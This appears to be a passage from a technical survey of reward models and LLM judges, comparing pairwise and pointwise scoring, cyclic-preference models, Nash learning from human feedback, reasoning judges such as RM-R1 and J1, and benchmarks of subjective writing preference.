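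The usual fix is to compare the answers in both orders and accept a verdict only if the two results agree, which doubles the number of comparisons. When the results disagree, Guan and Du pick a winner at random, while *Open Rubric System* (2026) records a tie.

Some pairwise models don't allow ties. PairRanker has no tie label, and if two training answers were equally close to the reference, the one in first position counted as the winner. A forced choice between two equally good answers is noise, but it looks the same as a real preference in a dataset or tournament.

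### A controlled test of the two protocols

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant stylistic features sway a judge more when it compares answers than when it scores them separately. They used four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. In the pairwise protocol, the judge saw the answers in both orders and chose A, B or a tie each time, and the researchers combined the two outputs. In the pointwise protocol, it scored each answer from 1 to 7.

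One experiment used answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on topics such as writing and reasoning. After each judge had chosen the answer it preferred, another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases under the pairwise protocol and about 9% under the pointwise one. The gap was similar for all four judges and all three styles.

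These numbers don't show how many of the switches were mistakes, because MT-Bench answers have no agreed ranking and a more confident tone may improve some of them. For example, tone is a large part of what makes a retirement card good.

The other experiment provides stronger evidence on this point. It used 400 queries with formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and the judges were instructed to assess only the formatting. When two answers followed every instruction and differed only in style, the pairwise judges declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, while the pointwise judges gave equal scores in 84.6% to 93.2%. When an answer broke one or two instructions but sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply and pointwise accuracy hardly changed.

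A seven-point scale gives equal scores to answers that differ slightly in quality, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards. The experiment doesn't measure this drawback of pointwise scoring. The study also didn't test judges that reason before giving a verdict, leaving that to future work.

Comparison often helps on tasks with right answers. Liu, Yao and colleagues trained a pairwise and a pointwise model on the same maths problems with the same compute. The pairwise model judged correctness with 67.3% accuracy, against 62.3% for the pointwise one. But it had a slight advantage, because each of its pairs contained two different final answers, so at most one could be right.

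Guan and Du compared their tournaments with a method in which the same judges approved or rejected each solution separately. The tournaments did better in all 15 combinations of task and model. But when Guan and Du replaced the judges for particular aspects with five samples from a judge asked only which solution was better, the tournaments did worse than separate approvals in 9 of 10 combinations. Specific criteria seem to have mattered at least as much as comparing solutions in pairs.

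These findings are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues. Comparing two answers draws the judge's attention to their differences, which helps when the difference is a calculation error but hurts when it is a tone that shouldn't count. With a card, the judge first has to work out whether the tone should count.

### Representing a cycle with one vector per answer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, developed a general preference model that processes each answer only once. Instead of a score, it gives each answer a vector. In the simplest version the vector has two coordinates, and the log-odds that A beats B are the cross product of the two vectors:

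$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1 = |a|\,|b| \sin\theta$$

θ is the counterclockwise angle from A's vector to B's. To represent the cycle, put the three cards on a circle, 120 degrees apart:

$$A = (1, 0), \qquad B = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad C = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The angles from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A are all 120 degrees. Each of the three cross products is therefore sin 120°, or about 0.87, and each card beats the next with probability 0.70. The model can also multiply the scores by a factor that depends on the query. A factor of 0.80 gives the two-thirds majorities of the three colleagues.

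Swapping two answers' vectors reverses the sign of the cross product and leaves its size unchanged, so the order of the answers can't affect which one is preferred. A hundred answers need a hundred passes through the network, after which the 4,950 comparisons are simple arithmetic. The Bradley–Terry model is a special case, since vectors of the form (r, 1) have the cross product r(A) − r(B). With enough coordinates, the vectors can represent any pattern of preferences among a finite set of answers. However, the design lacks the joint processing that motivated PairRM, because the network processes each answer separately.

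Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with artificial cycles. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences, while Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. The test used new pairings of answers from the training data, so it mainly shows what the models can represent. The comparison also makes the scalar models look worse than they are. Any ranking of three answers in a cycle gets only two of the three preferences right, so no scalar model could exceed 67% on balanced data, and three of the four scalar models came fairly close.

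On RewardBench, the general model raised the average score from 74.9 to 82.3 with a 2-billion-parameter base model and from 90.6 to 91.9 with an 8-billion-parameter one. RewardBench tests isolated pairs, which can't reveal a cycle of preferences, so the gain must come from something else, perhaps the extra coordinates or the query-dependent scaling.

The two-coordinate version can't represent an answer that beats every member of a cycle. An answer beats only those whose vectors lie in the half-circle counterclockwise from its own, so if it beats three others, all three lie in that half-circle. Within a half-circle, each vector beats all those further counterclockwise, so the three answers have a fixed order and can't form a cycle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that with four or more coordinates, the model can represent an answer that beats every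 member of some cycles, but that no fixed number of coordinates is enough for every cycle.

Their remedy is to add the two kinds of model together:

$$s(A \succ B) = \big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + c(A, B)$$

The difference in r is an ordinary Bradley–Terry gap that gives an overall ranking, and c is a general preference score that can represent cycles. Suppose A, B and C each have r = 0 and the vectors above, and a new card D has r = 2. With vectors of length 1 and no further scaling, c lies between −1 and 1, so D beats every other card, while A, B and C still form a cycle. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, Huang and colleagues report a modest gain of 1.23% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, though cycles may be rare in such data.

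### Nash learning from human feedback

Representing a cycle doesn't settle which card the policy should write. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed an answer called Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy answers the query, and its payoff is the probability that the preference model favors its answer. The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent π′:

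$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, at which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, a policy that always writes A loses to an opponent that always writes C, winning only 1/3 of the time. Suppose instead that the policy writes the cards with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. Its probability of winning is

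$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p_C - p_B}{6} \text{ against A}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p_A - p_C}{6} \text{ against B}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p_B - p_A}{6} \text{ against C}$$

The three fractions after 1/2 add up to zero, so unless they are all zero, at least one is negative and the opponent can exploit it. Writing each card one third of the time is the only policy that guarantees a win rate of 1/2 against any opponent. A scalar model gives the three cards equal scores, so a policy that always writes A scores just as well under it.

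The game also improves on a score when preferences don't form a cycle. In Xing's example, a majority prefers A to each of the other cards, but the best Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. In the game, a policy that always writes A beats, on average, any policy that sometimes writes another card, so the equilibrium is to always write A.

The equilibrium is only as good as the preference model behind it. If that model favors an assertive tone, as the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study did, the winning strategy is to sound assertive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use general preference optimization to train a policy against its own earlier versions. They prove convergence for the average of the policies from all the rounds, but developers would normally deploy the last policy, which the proof does not cover.

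Their results on AlpacaEval 2.0 are mixed. After three rounds of training with a 2-billion-parameter general preference model, the policy won 48.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, while a policy trained the same way with a Bradley–Terry model won 44.2%. But the first policy's answers were 20% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 37.7% against 42.2%. With 8-billion-parameter preference models, the general model's policy again had the higher win rate before the correction and the lower one after it, and its answers were 65% longer.

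Huang and colleagues use a training schedule that starts with the overall ranking and gradually adds the cyclic part. They report a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on the same benchmark, higher than that of policies trained with either older model. Because both the preference model and the schedule changed, that comparison doesn't separate their effects.

None of these methods takes into account which user is asking. If 55% of an office prefers card A to card B and there are no other cards, the equilibrium is to always choose A, so the other 45% never get the card they prefer. In the three-card cycle, each colleague gets their favorite card one time in three, by chance.

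## From Critique-out-Loud to RM-R1: writing a judgment before scoring

A scalar model or PairRM judges in one pass through the network. A language model that writes first makes another pass for every token, and each pass can draw on everything it has written so far. If it has noted that card C has nothing about the colleague, it can use that note when it chooses a score. Researchers have turned such text into a reward in several ways since 2023, and their results differ on how much the writing itself contributes.

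### Prompting a judge

The simplest way to judge answers with a language model is to ask an existing model which answer is better, without training it further. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested judges that compared two answers, graded a single answer, or graded with a reference solution provided. GPT-4's choices matched people's more than 80% of the time, about as often as people's choices matched each other.

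The LLM judges also had clear weaknesses. When GPT-4 compared two very similar answers in both orders, it reached the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Padding a list by rephrasing and repeating its items fooled GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model on 21 of 23 answers, but GPT-4 on only two. On maths questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials. The answers it was judging could mislead it even on a problem it solved correctly when asked separately. Prompting it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

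### A critique, then a number

A prompted judge isn't trained on preference pairs, and it usually predicts them less accurately than a trained scalar model. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*. Their model, CLoud, writes a critique of one answer, and an output layer then turns the query, answer and critique into a score.

For the training data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each prompt. The larger Llama-3.1-405B chose the better answer and wrote a critique of each. CLoud first learns to imitate these critiques. It then writes its own critiques of the same answers, which replace the larger model's. Finally, the output layer learns from the new critiques with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the model continues training on critiques so that it doesn't lose the ability to write them.

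Writing a critique first could help a reward model score responses to unfamiliar queries. Suppose the training pairs contain no greetings cards. A scalar model has to map C straight to a number and may just reward its polish. CLoud can draw on what it learned about cards in pretraining and write that the verse would suit anyone leaving any office. The output layer then only needs to have learned that such criticisms go with low scores.

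On RewardBench, CLoud beat scalar models trained on the same pairs by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with 70 billion. The gains were smaller when it selected answers in best-of-16 on Arena-Hard, where the win rate rose by 1.84 points with the smaller model and 0.89 with the larger, and averaging over several critiques added nothing. CLoud was trained on critiques by Llama-3.1-405B, which also judged Arena-Hard and may have favored it for that reason. The scalar models were not trained on those critiques, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of writing a critique from the benefit of extra training data.

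The second training step was essential. When Ankner and colleagues trained the output layer on the larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own, RewardBench accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the small model and 3.03 for the large one. The output layer had been trained on a kind of critique it would never receive in use. The small model's loss was bigger than its whole gain over the scalar model.

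The quality of the critiques also matters. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), a forerunner of CLoud, added critiques written by other models to the preference data. With a 7-billion-parameter base, critiques by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning queries from 54.5% to 75.0%, while critiques by a small Llama 2 chat model lowered it to 43.1%.

### The probability of "Yes"

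Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without the extra output layer. Their model reads a problem and a solution, writes out a check, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The reward is the probability of the token "Yes", averaged over K separately written checks v₁ to v_K:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_k)$$

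If three checks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the reward is their average, 0.7, so one bad check has a limited effect on the reward. The network has also learned a lot during pretraining about when "Yes" is a fitting answer, whereas a new output layer starts from random weights.

The maths training data consisted of correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, with checks written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Keeping only the checks that reached the right verdict didn't ensure quality, because a worthless check still has an even chance of ending in the right "Yes" or "No". Gemini was therefore given a correct reference solution while writing each check, but nobody can supply an equivalent for an open-ended task like writing a retirement card.

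With 32 checks per solution, best-of-N raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On MATH, which has much harder competition problems absent from the training data, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%. These gains are measured against taking a single solution, so they overstate the advantage over a scalar model. In a direct comparison on other unfamiliar maths, the generative verifier led the scalar one by 0.5 points on elementary questions and 3.5 on abstract algebra. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as a scalar verifier or slightly better. Written reasoning clearly helped here, but every task had a right answer, and Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues left open-ended tasks to future work.

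### Training a judge on its own reasoning

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, included general chat. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompted it to compare two answers, and sampled its reasoning and verdicts on labeled pairs. Some judgments ended in the right verdict (j⁺) and some in the wrong one (j⁻). Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, then made the successful judgments more likely:

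$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(j^+)}{\pi_0(j^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(j^-)}{\pi_0(j^-)}\right)$$

Here π is the judge in training, π₀ is the reference judge and β is a scaling constant. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the change in a judgment's log-probability in place of an answer's score. The judge chooses between two answers, and the share of sampled judgments that favor an answer can serve as the probability that it is preferred.

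One set of judges was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 pairs on general instructions. On new pairs from the same dataset, the reasoning judge scored 73.9%, and the Bradley–Terry model, PairRM and a generative judge that wrote only its verdict scored about the same. On RewardBench, which none of them had been trained on, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, the verdict-only judge 78.9% and the untrained model 77.8%.

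The reasoning judge's three-point lead was measured using a majority vote over 32 samples. Mahan and colleagues put the gain from voting on RewardBench at 3.8 points, so a single written judgment might have had no lead. The lead was also concentrated in safety queries. On chat and reasoning queries, the verdict-only judge did about as well.

Writing out reasoning before the verdict helped far more after training on UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic. The reasoning judge was slightly worse than the other trained models on pairs similar to its training data, at 90.2% against about 94%. But on RewardBench's reasoning queries it scored 87.2%, while the verdict-only judge scored 70.8% and the Bradley–Terry model did worse than guessing. On RewardBench's other queries, which include chat, the reasoning judge scored 75.0%, three points below the untrained model.

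The failed judgments were necessary for training, since ordinary fine-tuning on the successful ones alone barely improved on the untrained model. Another variant was trained on reasoning written to justify an answer already known to be right. It matched the best judge on familiar pairs but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench, probably because, as with CLoud, the training text differed from what the judge would write unaided.

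### GRAM and the case for generative training without text

Mahan and colleagues' verdict-only judge suggests that much of the benefit may come from keeping the language model's own output layer, whether or not the model writes any reasoning. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger test. Its models read a query and two answers and predict a single token, "A" or "B". To score one answer, they compare it with a reference answer in both orders and average the two probabilities that it wins.

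Trained on the same 400,000 pairs, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters scored higher than a plain generative one on data similar to the training data (69.3% to 66.8%), but lower on RewardBench (74.1% to 80.0%). Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same reversal. Neither kind of model wrote any reasoning, so written reasoning can't explain the difference.

Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that the scalar loss makes it too easy for a capable network to fit the training pairs closely, while reading the prompt and both answers in one sequence is a harder and more varied task. The losses are nearly the same. If Z_A and Z_B are the network's raw scores for the two tokens and A is the preferred answer, the generative loss is −log σ(Z_A − Z_B), which has exactly the Bradley–Terry form. But each raw score depends on both answers, as in PairRM, so the test changes both the output layer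 and whether the network reads the answers side by side. Mahan and colleagues' results suggest that side-by-side reading doesn't fully explain the difference in results, because their verdict-only judge also beat PairRM on RewardBench.

GRAM itself adds a preliminary stage in which the model learns to write two answers to each query, with no preference labels. It also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With d = Z_A − Z_B and a smoothing factor ε, the loss becomes

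$$L = -\log \sigma(d) + \varepsilon d$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(d) = 1 − ε. GRAM sets ε to 0.1, so the loss is lowest when the model is 90% confident. The full method scored 70.4% on familiar data and 85.1% on RewardBench, so a generative model can gain a lot on unfamiliar queries without writing an explanation.

### RM-R1: rewarding the verdict

The next step was to treat the judge as a policy and train its reasoning by reinforcement learning. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) prompts its judge to classify each query as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning query, the judge solves the problem itself before looking for errors, which helps keep wrong answers from misleading it as they misled GPT-4. For a chat query, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies the weights, compares the answers on each criterion and names the winner.

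The judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 examples of such reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first versions. About a quarter reached the wrong verdict, mostly on harder chat queries, so OpenAI's o3 rewrote those with access to the correct verdict. GRPO then trains the judge on 64,000 preference pairs. The judge writes seven judgments of each pair and gets +1 for each verdict that matches the label and −1 for each that doesn't. If five of the seven match, each of those five gets an advantage of about +0.63, and each of the other two gets about −1.58.

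The best 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 averaged 81.5 on three benchmarks, against 78.8 for the best scalar model in the comparison, which had 70 billion parameters. On RewardBench, the scalar model scored higher, 95.1 to 90.9. RM-R1's largest gains were in maths and code.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter base to output only the verdict:

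| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, all the data | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| RM-R1, all the data | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |
| Verdict only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Imitated reasoning, about 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |

Reasoning made almost no difference on RewardBench but a large one on RMB, which covers 49 everyday situations involving helpfulness or harmlessness. The RMB result is the best evidence in these studies that written judgments help outside maths and code. The rows with 9,000 pairs are the cleaner comparison because both models learned by imitation, whereas in the other two rows only one model used reinforcement learning. But the reasoning examples in the cleaner comparison still carried knowledge from Claude and o3 that bare labels don't contain.

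A second ablation, on RewardBench only, added the components one at a time. Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt raised the base model's score from 85.8 to 89.5. Rubrics, query sorting and imitation then added 0.6 or 0.7 points each. On the easier chat queries, the base model scored 95.8, and no trained version scored higher.

A correct verdict can still rest on a bad reason. In an example from Chen and colleagues, RM-R1 compares two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease. It gives accuracy a weight of 40% and picks the labeled winner, partly because the other list includes "vision loss", which it calls atypical. But vision loss is a known complication of the disease, which can damage the retina. GRPO would still have given this judgment full reward. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses human critiques to improve generative reward models. It splits a model's critique into separate claims for matching,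 so that the reasons can be assessed separately from the verdict.

### J1: synthetic pairs and human preferences

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang et al., 2025) trained Llama judges with GRPO on 5,000 maths problems and 17,000 prompts from real chats, without human labels. To create a rejected answer for a chat prompt, a language model altered the request and answered the altered version. If the request was for a retirement card, the rejected answer might congratulate someone on a promotion. The labels on such pairs are reliable, but a judge trained on them learns to notice answers to the wrong request and learns little about which of two suitable cards is better.

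Training raised the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge's score from 65.7% to 72.9% on questions with checkable answers, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on 10,200 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a change about the size of the sampling error. On the same votes, a Llama judge trained with DPO on J1's data scored 65.6%, and one trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 66.1%. A 27-billion-parameter scalar model scored 68.3%, slightly above R1 at 68.0%. The 8-billion-parameter J1 gained 3.9 points on the votes, but it started from a much lower score.

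J1's ablations provide less evidence about the effect of reasoning than RM-R1's, because none of them includes a judge trained to answer without reasoning. Two different prompts for the reasoning gave similar results. Adding a penalty for wrong verdicts changed scores by up to six points on one small benchmark, but GRPO's usual normalization makes the rewards with and without the penalty equivalent, so differences of that size may be variation between training runs.

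Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise version, which writes its reasoning about one answer and then scores it from 0 to 10. It earns a reward when the preferred answer of a pair gets the higher score. On the checkable questions, the 8-billion-parameter version ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly and tied on 9.4%. Breaking the ties by coin flip would bring it to 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise version, which scored 59.2% with the answers in one order and 58.4% in the other.

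## Two benchmarks of subjective preference that disagree

Training helped J1 a lot on questions with checkable answers but hardly at all on predicting human votes. Those votes cover everything people ask a chatbot, so they give little evidence about poems or greetings cards in particular. Two 2026 benchmarks test reward models directly on subjective queries. Generative models win by a wide margin on one, while small scalar models match or beat much larger generative models on the other.

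### WritingPreferenceBench: 81.8% against 52.7%

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognize good writing once obvious mistakes are removed. Two writing instructors drafted briefs for 51 kinds of text in eight genres, from poems to product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the briefs into full requests. One request was for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models wrote five answers to each request. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or clear departures from the request.

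For WritingPreferenceBench, eleven annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the answers from 0 to 3. A competent but predictable text got 2, and an original one fit for publication got 3. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better answer and the scores differed by at least one point. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The rule favors shared taste by dropping many of the pairs people disagree about.

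The headline accuracies of 52.7% for scalar models and 81.8% for generative ones aren't comparable. The first is the average of four scalar models over both languages, while the second is the score of the best of three generative models in its better language.

| Model | Output | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
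| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |

The three generative models average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese, against 52.3% and 53.1% for the scalar models. Their lead is still clear, but it is 15 points in English and 9 in Chinese instead of 29. Most of the lead comes from one version of RM-R1. The other two average 59.7% in English, below RM-Mistral-7B. All three versions learned to judge through reinforcement learning on verdicts, so the generative design can't explain why one is 25 points better than another of the same size.

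The scalar results also have problems. Nvidia built AceMath-7B to score solutions to maths problems, so there was little reason to expect it to judge poetry well. Its English results match those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B to the decimal in seven of the eight genres and in the overall average. Two models so different in size and purpose would almost never match this closely, so one row was almost certainly copied from the other by mistake. Without these two rows, the scalar average in English rises to 57.9%.

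Ying and colleagues describe the scalar models' results as statistically indistinguishable from chance, which is wrong for the models taken individually. With 1,200 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so RM-Mistral-7B's 62.6% is far above chance. The claim that scalar models fail badly in particular genres rests on very few pairs. The most striking example is AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, but nearly all the scores in that column are multiples of one eleventh, which implies that there were only 11 pairs and AceMath got two right.

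The benchmark is also supposed to balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, but in English the preferred answers average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are much closer, at about 960 and 790, so a minority of very long answers must cause most of the difference. A judge that favored long answers would have scored higher as a result, and the published results don't show which judges favored them.

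The same study contains evidence against written reasoning as the explanation for the best model's lead. Fourteen general-purpose language models compared the two answers and justified their choices, but they averaged only 53.9%. The best of them, Doubao-1.5-Pro, reached 68.7% in English, while OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, got 48.1%. The cause of the leading model's 81.8% remains unclear. Training as a judge may be part of it, but the two weaker versions of RM-R1 were also trained as judges.

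### RMGAP: four answers, each right for one request

WritingPreferenceBench assumes that one answer is better for readers in general. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) instead tests preferences that the user states. For example, someone asking for a retirement card might add that the colleague can't stand sentiment. The benchmark has 1,097 instances covering chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

For each original prompt, language models wrote four answers in different styles. Each style was defined by a level from 1 to 5 on five scales: formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The differences between any two styles, added across the five scales, had to total at least eight levels. Another language model then read the four answers and wrote a new request for each, describing a situation that the answer would suit best. In an example about the meaning of armed robbery, a terse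 legal definition is matched with a request from someone preparing court documents, and a long, chatty explanation with one from someone who has to address teenagers at a safety workshop. Each request also has two paraphrases.

With this design, a reward model can't succeed by applying a fixed taste. If it ranks the four answers in the same order for every request, it gets exactly 50% of the comparisons right, because each pair of answers appears twice, once with each answer as the right one. It also picks the right answer for one request in four, a best-of-four accuracy of 25%.

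The best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.16% on best-of-four. These scores show that a scalar model can learn to apply different criteria to different requests.

The highest best-of-four result among all 24 entries was hardly better, at 49.27%, though that is about twice what guessing would give. Zhou and Li present this as a serious limitation, and a reward model that picks the wrong answer half the time is a poor guide. But the model has to get all three comparisons in a set right. If these were independent, 70% accuracy on pairs would give only 34% on best-of-four.

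RMGAP includes no generative models trained as judges, so it can't show that trained scalar models beat them. Eight of its 24 entries are scalar reward models, and two derive a score from policies trained with DPO. The other 14 come from five general-purpose language models, such as Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3.2, which received a prompt but no training as judges. One of these, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, scored the 49.27% when ranking all four answers at once and also reached 69.77% on pairs. An untrained judge therefore tied with the best scalar model, though it has about 30 times as many parameters.

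The way a score was obtained made an enormous difference. Zhou and Li used Qwen2.5-7B in four ways:

| How Qwen2.5-7B judged | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probability of answering "YES" when asked if the answer is good | 66.81 |
| Probability of writing the answer itself | 61.30 |
| Ranking of all four answers | 58.23 |
| Whole-number score from 1 to 10 | 43.77 |

The last result is worse than fixed taste or guessing, probably because of ties. RMGAP counts a comparison as correct only if the right answer gets a strictly higher score, so a tie counts as an error. If the model's untied scores were as accurate as its "YES" probabilities, about a third of the comparisons must have been ties. Ties are a defect in a reward for GRPO, but they show that the scale is coarse, not that the model prefers the wrong style.

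Writing was the worst domain for 13 of the 14 generative entries by pairwise accuracy, and the other entry scored near chance in every domain. The best generative entry scored 65.60% on writing, about two points below the best scalar model's 67.69%, so the weakness is not always large. Zhou and Li suggest that answer length is the cause, since the writing answers average 1,454 tokens and are the longest in the benchmark.

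The difference was larger when requests were paraphrased. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked the four answers the same way under all three wordings of a request 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. But the ranking method also shuffled the answers before showing them to the model, so some of Qwen3's inconsistency could be position bias, which can't affect a model that scores each answer separately.

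There is also some reason to doubt the labels. Language models wrote all the answers and requests, and people inspected only a fifth of the instances. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the two models that checked whether each request favored its intended answer. When it ranked the answers without knowing which was intended, it put the intended one first only 46.75% of the time. This may be because approving a match is easier than finding one, but some requests may also favor their intended answers only weakly.

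### Long answers

A third benchmark, *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), falls between the other two. Its answers are at least 200 tokens long, and those for writing average well over 2,000. In four of the five task types, a reward model has to pick the best of four answers, a format introduced in *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The fifth, mathematical reasoning, uses pairs with a checkable result. For the open-ended tasks, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each request and scored the answers on them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed that the chosen answer beat the other three.

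Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a scalar model with only 3 billion parameters, came first with 74.9%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 74.6% and Claude Opus 4 with 74.4%. Its lead over GPT-4.1 comes entirely from question answering, where it scored 87.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 58.0%. The two were about level on writing and reasoning, and GPT-4.1 was well ahead on chat and on answers based on retrieved documents. The overall lead of 0.3 points is therefore weak evidence in favor of scalar models.

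The ranking depended on the task. On reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a generative model, scored 90.2%, while no scalar model scored above 78.7%. On writing, the best scalar model, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 83.1%, and the best generative model scored 79.4%. This fits a pattern from the studies of written judgments, in which working through a problem helps a judge most on tasks that require reasoning.

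Here too, the generative models had far lower accuracy when they rated answers one at a time than when they chose between them directly. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 69.0% to 29.2%. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to ties, which again count as errors. The row for Claude Opus 4 contains a mistake, since its overall score of 58.9% is lower than its score on every task. If the task scores are correct, rating answers one at a time doesn't always lower accuracy, because Opus 4 did better that way on chat, by 82.5% to 75.4%, and about as well on writing.

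Generative models trained as judges did badly because they had learned to choose between two answers, and many couldn't produce a valid verdict on four. This failure has little to do with how well they judge subjective preferences. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B gave an invalid reply in 69% of cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that such judges can hardly be used for best-of-N. A knockout tournament of pairs would have avoided the problem but required more comparisons.

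GPT-4o produced the scores behind the labels, yet when it chose directly among four writing answers, it agreed with the labels only 56.9% of the time. Gemini's check removed some pairs, but that could hardly account for all of the disagreement. GPT-4o evidently judged differently when given a list of criteria.

A separate experiment supports the idea that length hurts generative judges. Huang and colleagues inserted factual errors or harmful phrases into answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and put correct or harmless text at the same places in the paired answers. GPT-4o's accuracy generally declined as the answers grew longer, and it was least accurate on errors in the middle. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model was less affected by length but was more accurate on errors near the end. The experiment tested error detection rather than judgments of style, so it makes length a plausible explanation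 for RMGAP's writing results but doesn't confirm it.

### Training both kinds of model on the same stories

None of these benchmarks holds the training data constant when comparing scalar and generative models on taste. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) did so in *LitBench*, using stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing. Each pair contained two stories responding to the same prompt, and the one with more votes counted as better. They required at least 10 votes per story and a clear difference within each pair. They also kept only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later, so that extra time online couldn't explain its votes. They then removed pairs until the shorter story won about as often as the longer one.

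*LitBench* trained scalar models with the Bradley–Terry loss and generative models that output only "A" or "B" on the same 43,827 pairs of stories. On 2,480 newer pairs, the best model of each kind was right about 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In *RRC*, however, the generative model ranked answers clearly better than the scalar model when both were trained on the same preference dataset, so the tie on stories may not extend to other queries.

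A generative model that first wrote out its reasons did worse, at 72%. It had learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, and the training method seems to matter. Raychev and colleagues later compared ways of training a 4-billion-parameter judge to reason about stories from the same source. The judge scored 60.0% untrained, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO, which was higher than a judge of the same size that answered immediately. The labels came from a larger judge, not directly from readers, and the study included no scalar models. Still, it is good evidence that reasoning about fiction needn't lower accuracy.

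The quality of the pairs made a bigger difference than the type of model. Fein and colleagues trained a small scalar model on less filtered versions of the data. When the pairs weren't controlled for posting time, accuracy stopped improving at 65%, even though the model trained on far more pairs. Without the correction for length, accuracy stopped improving at 70%, and the model strongly favored longer stories.

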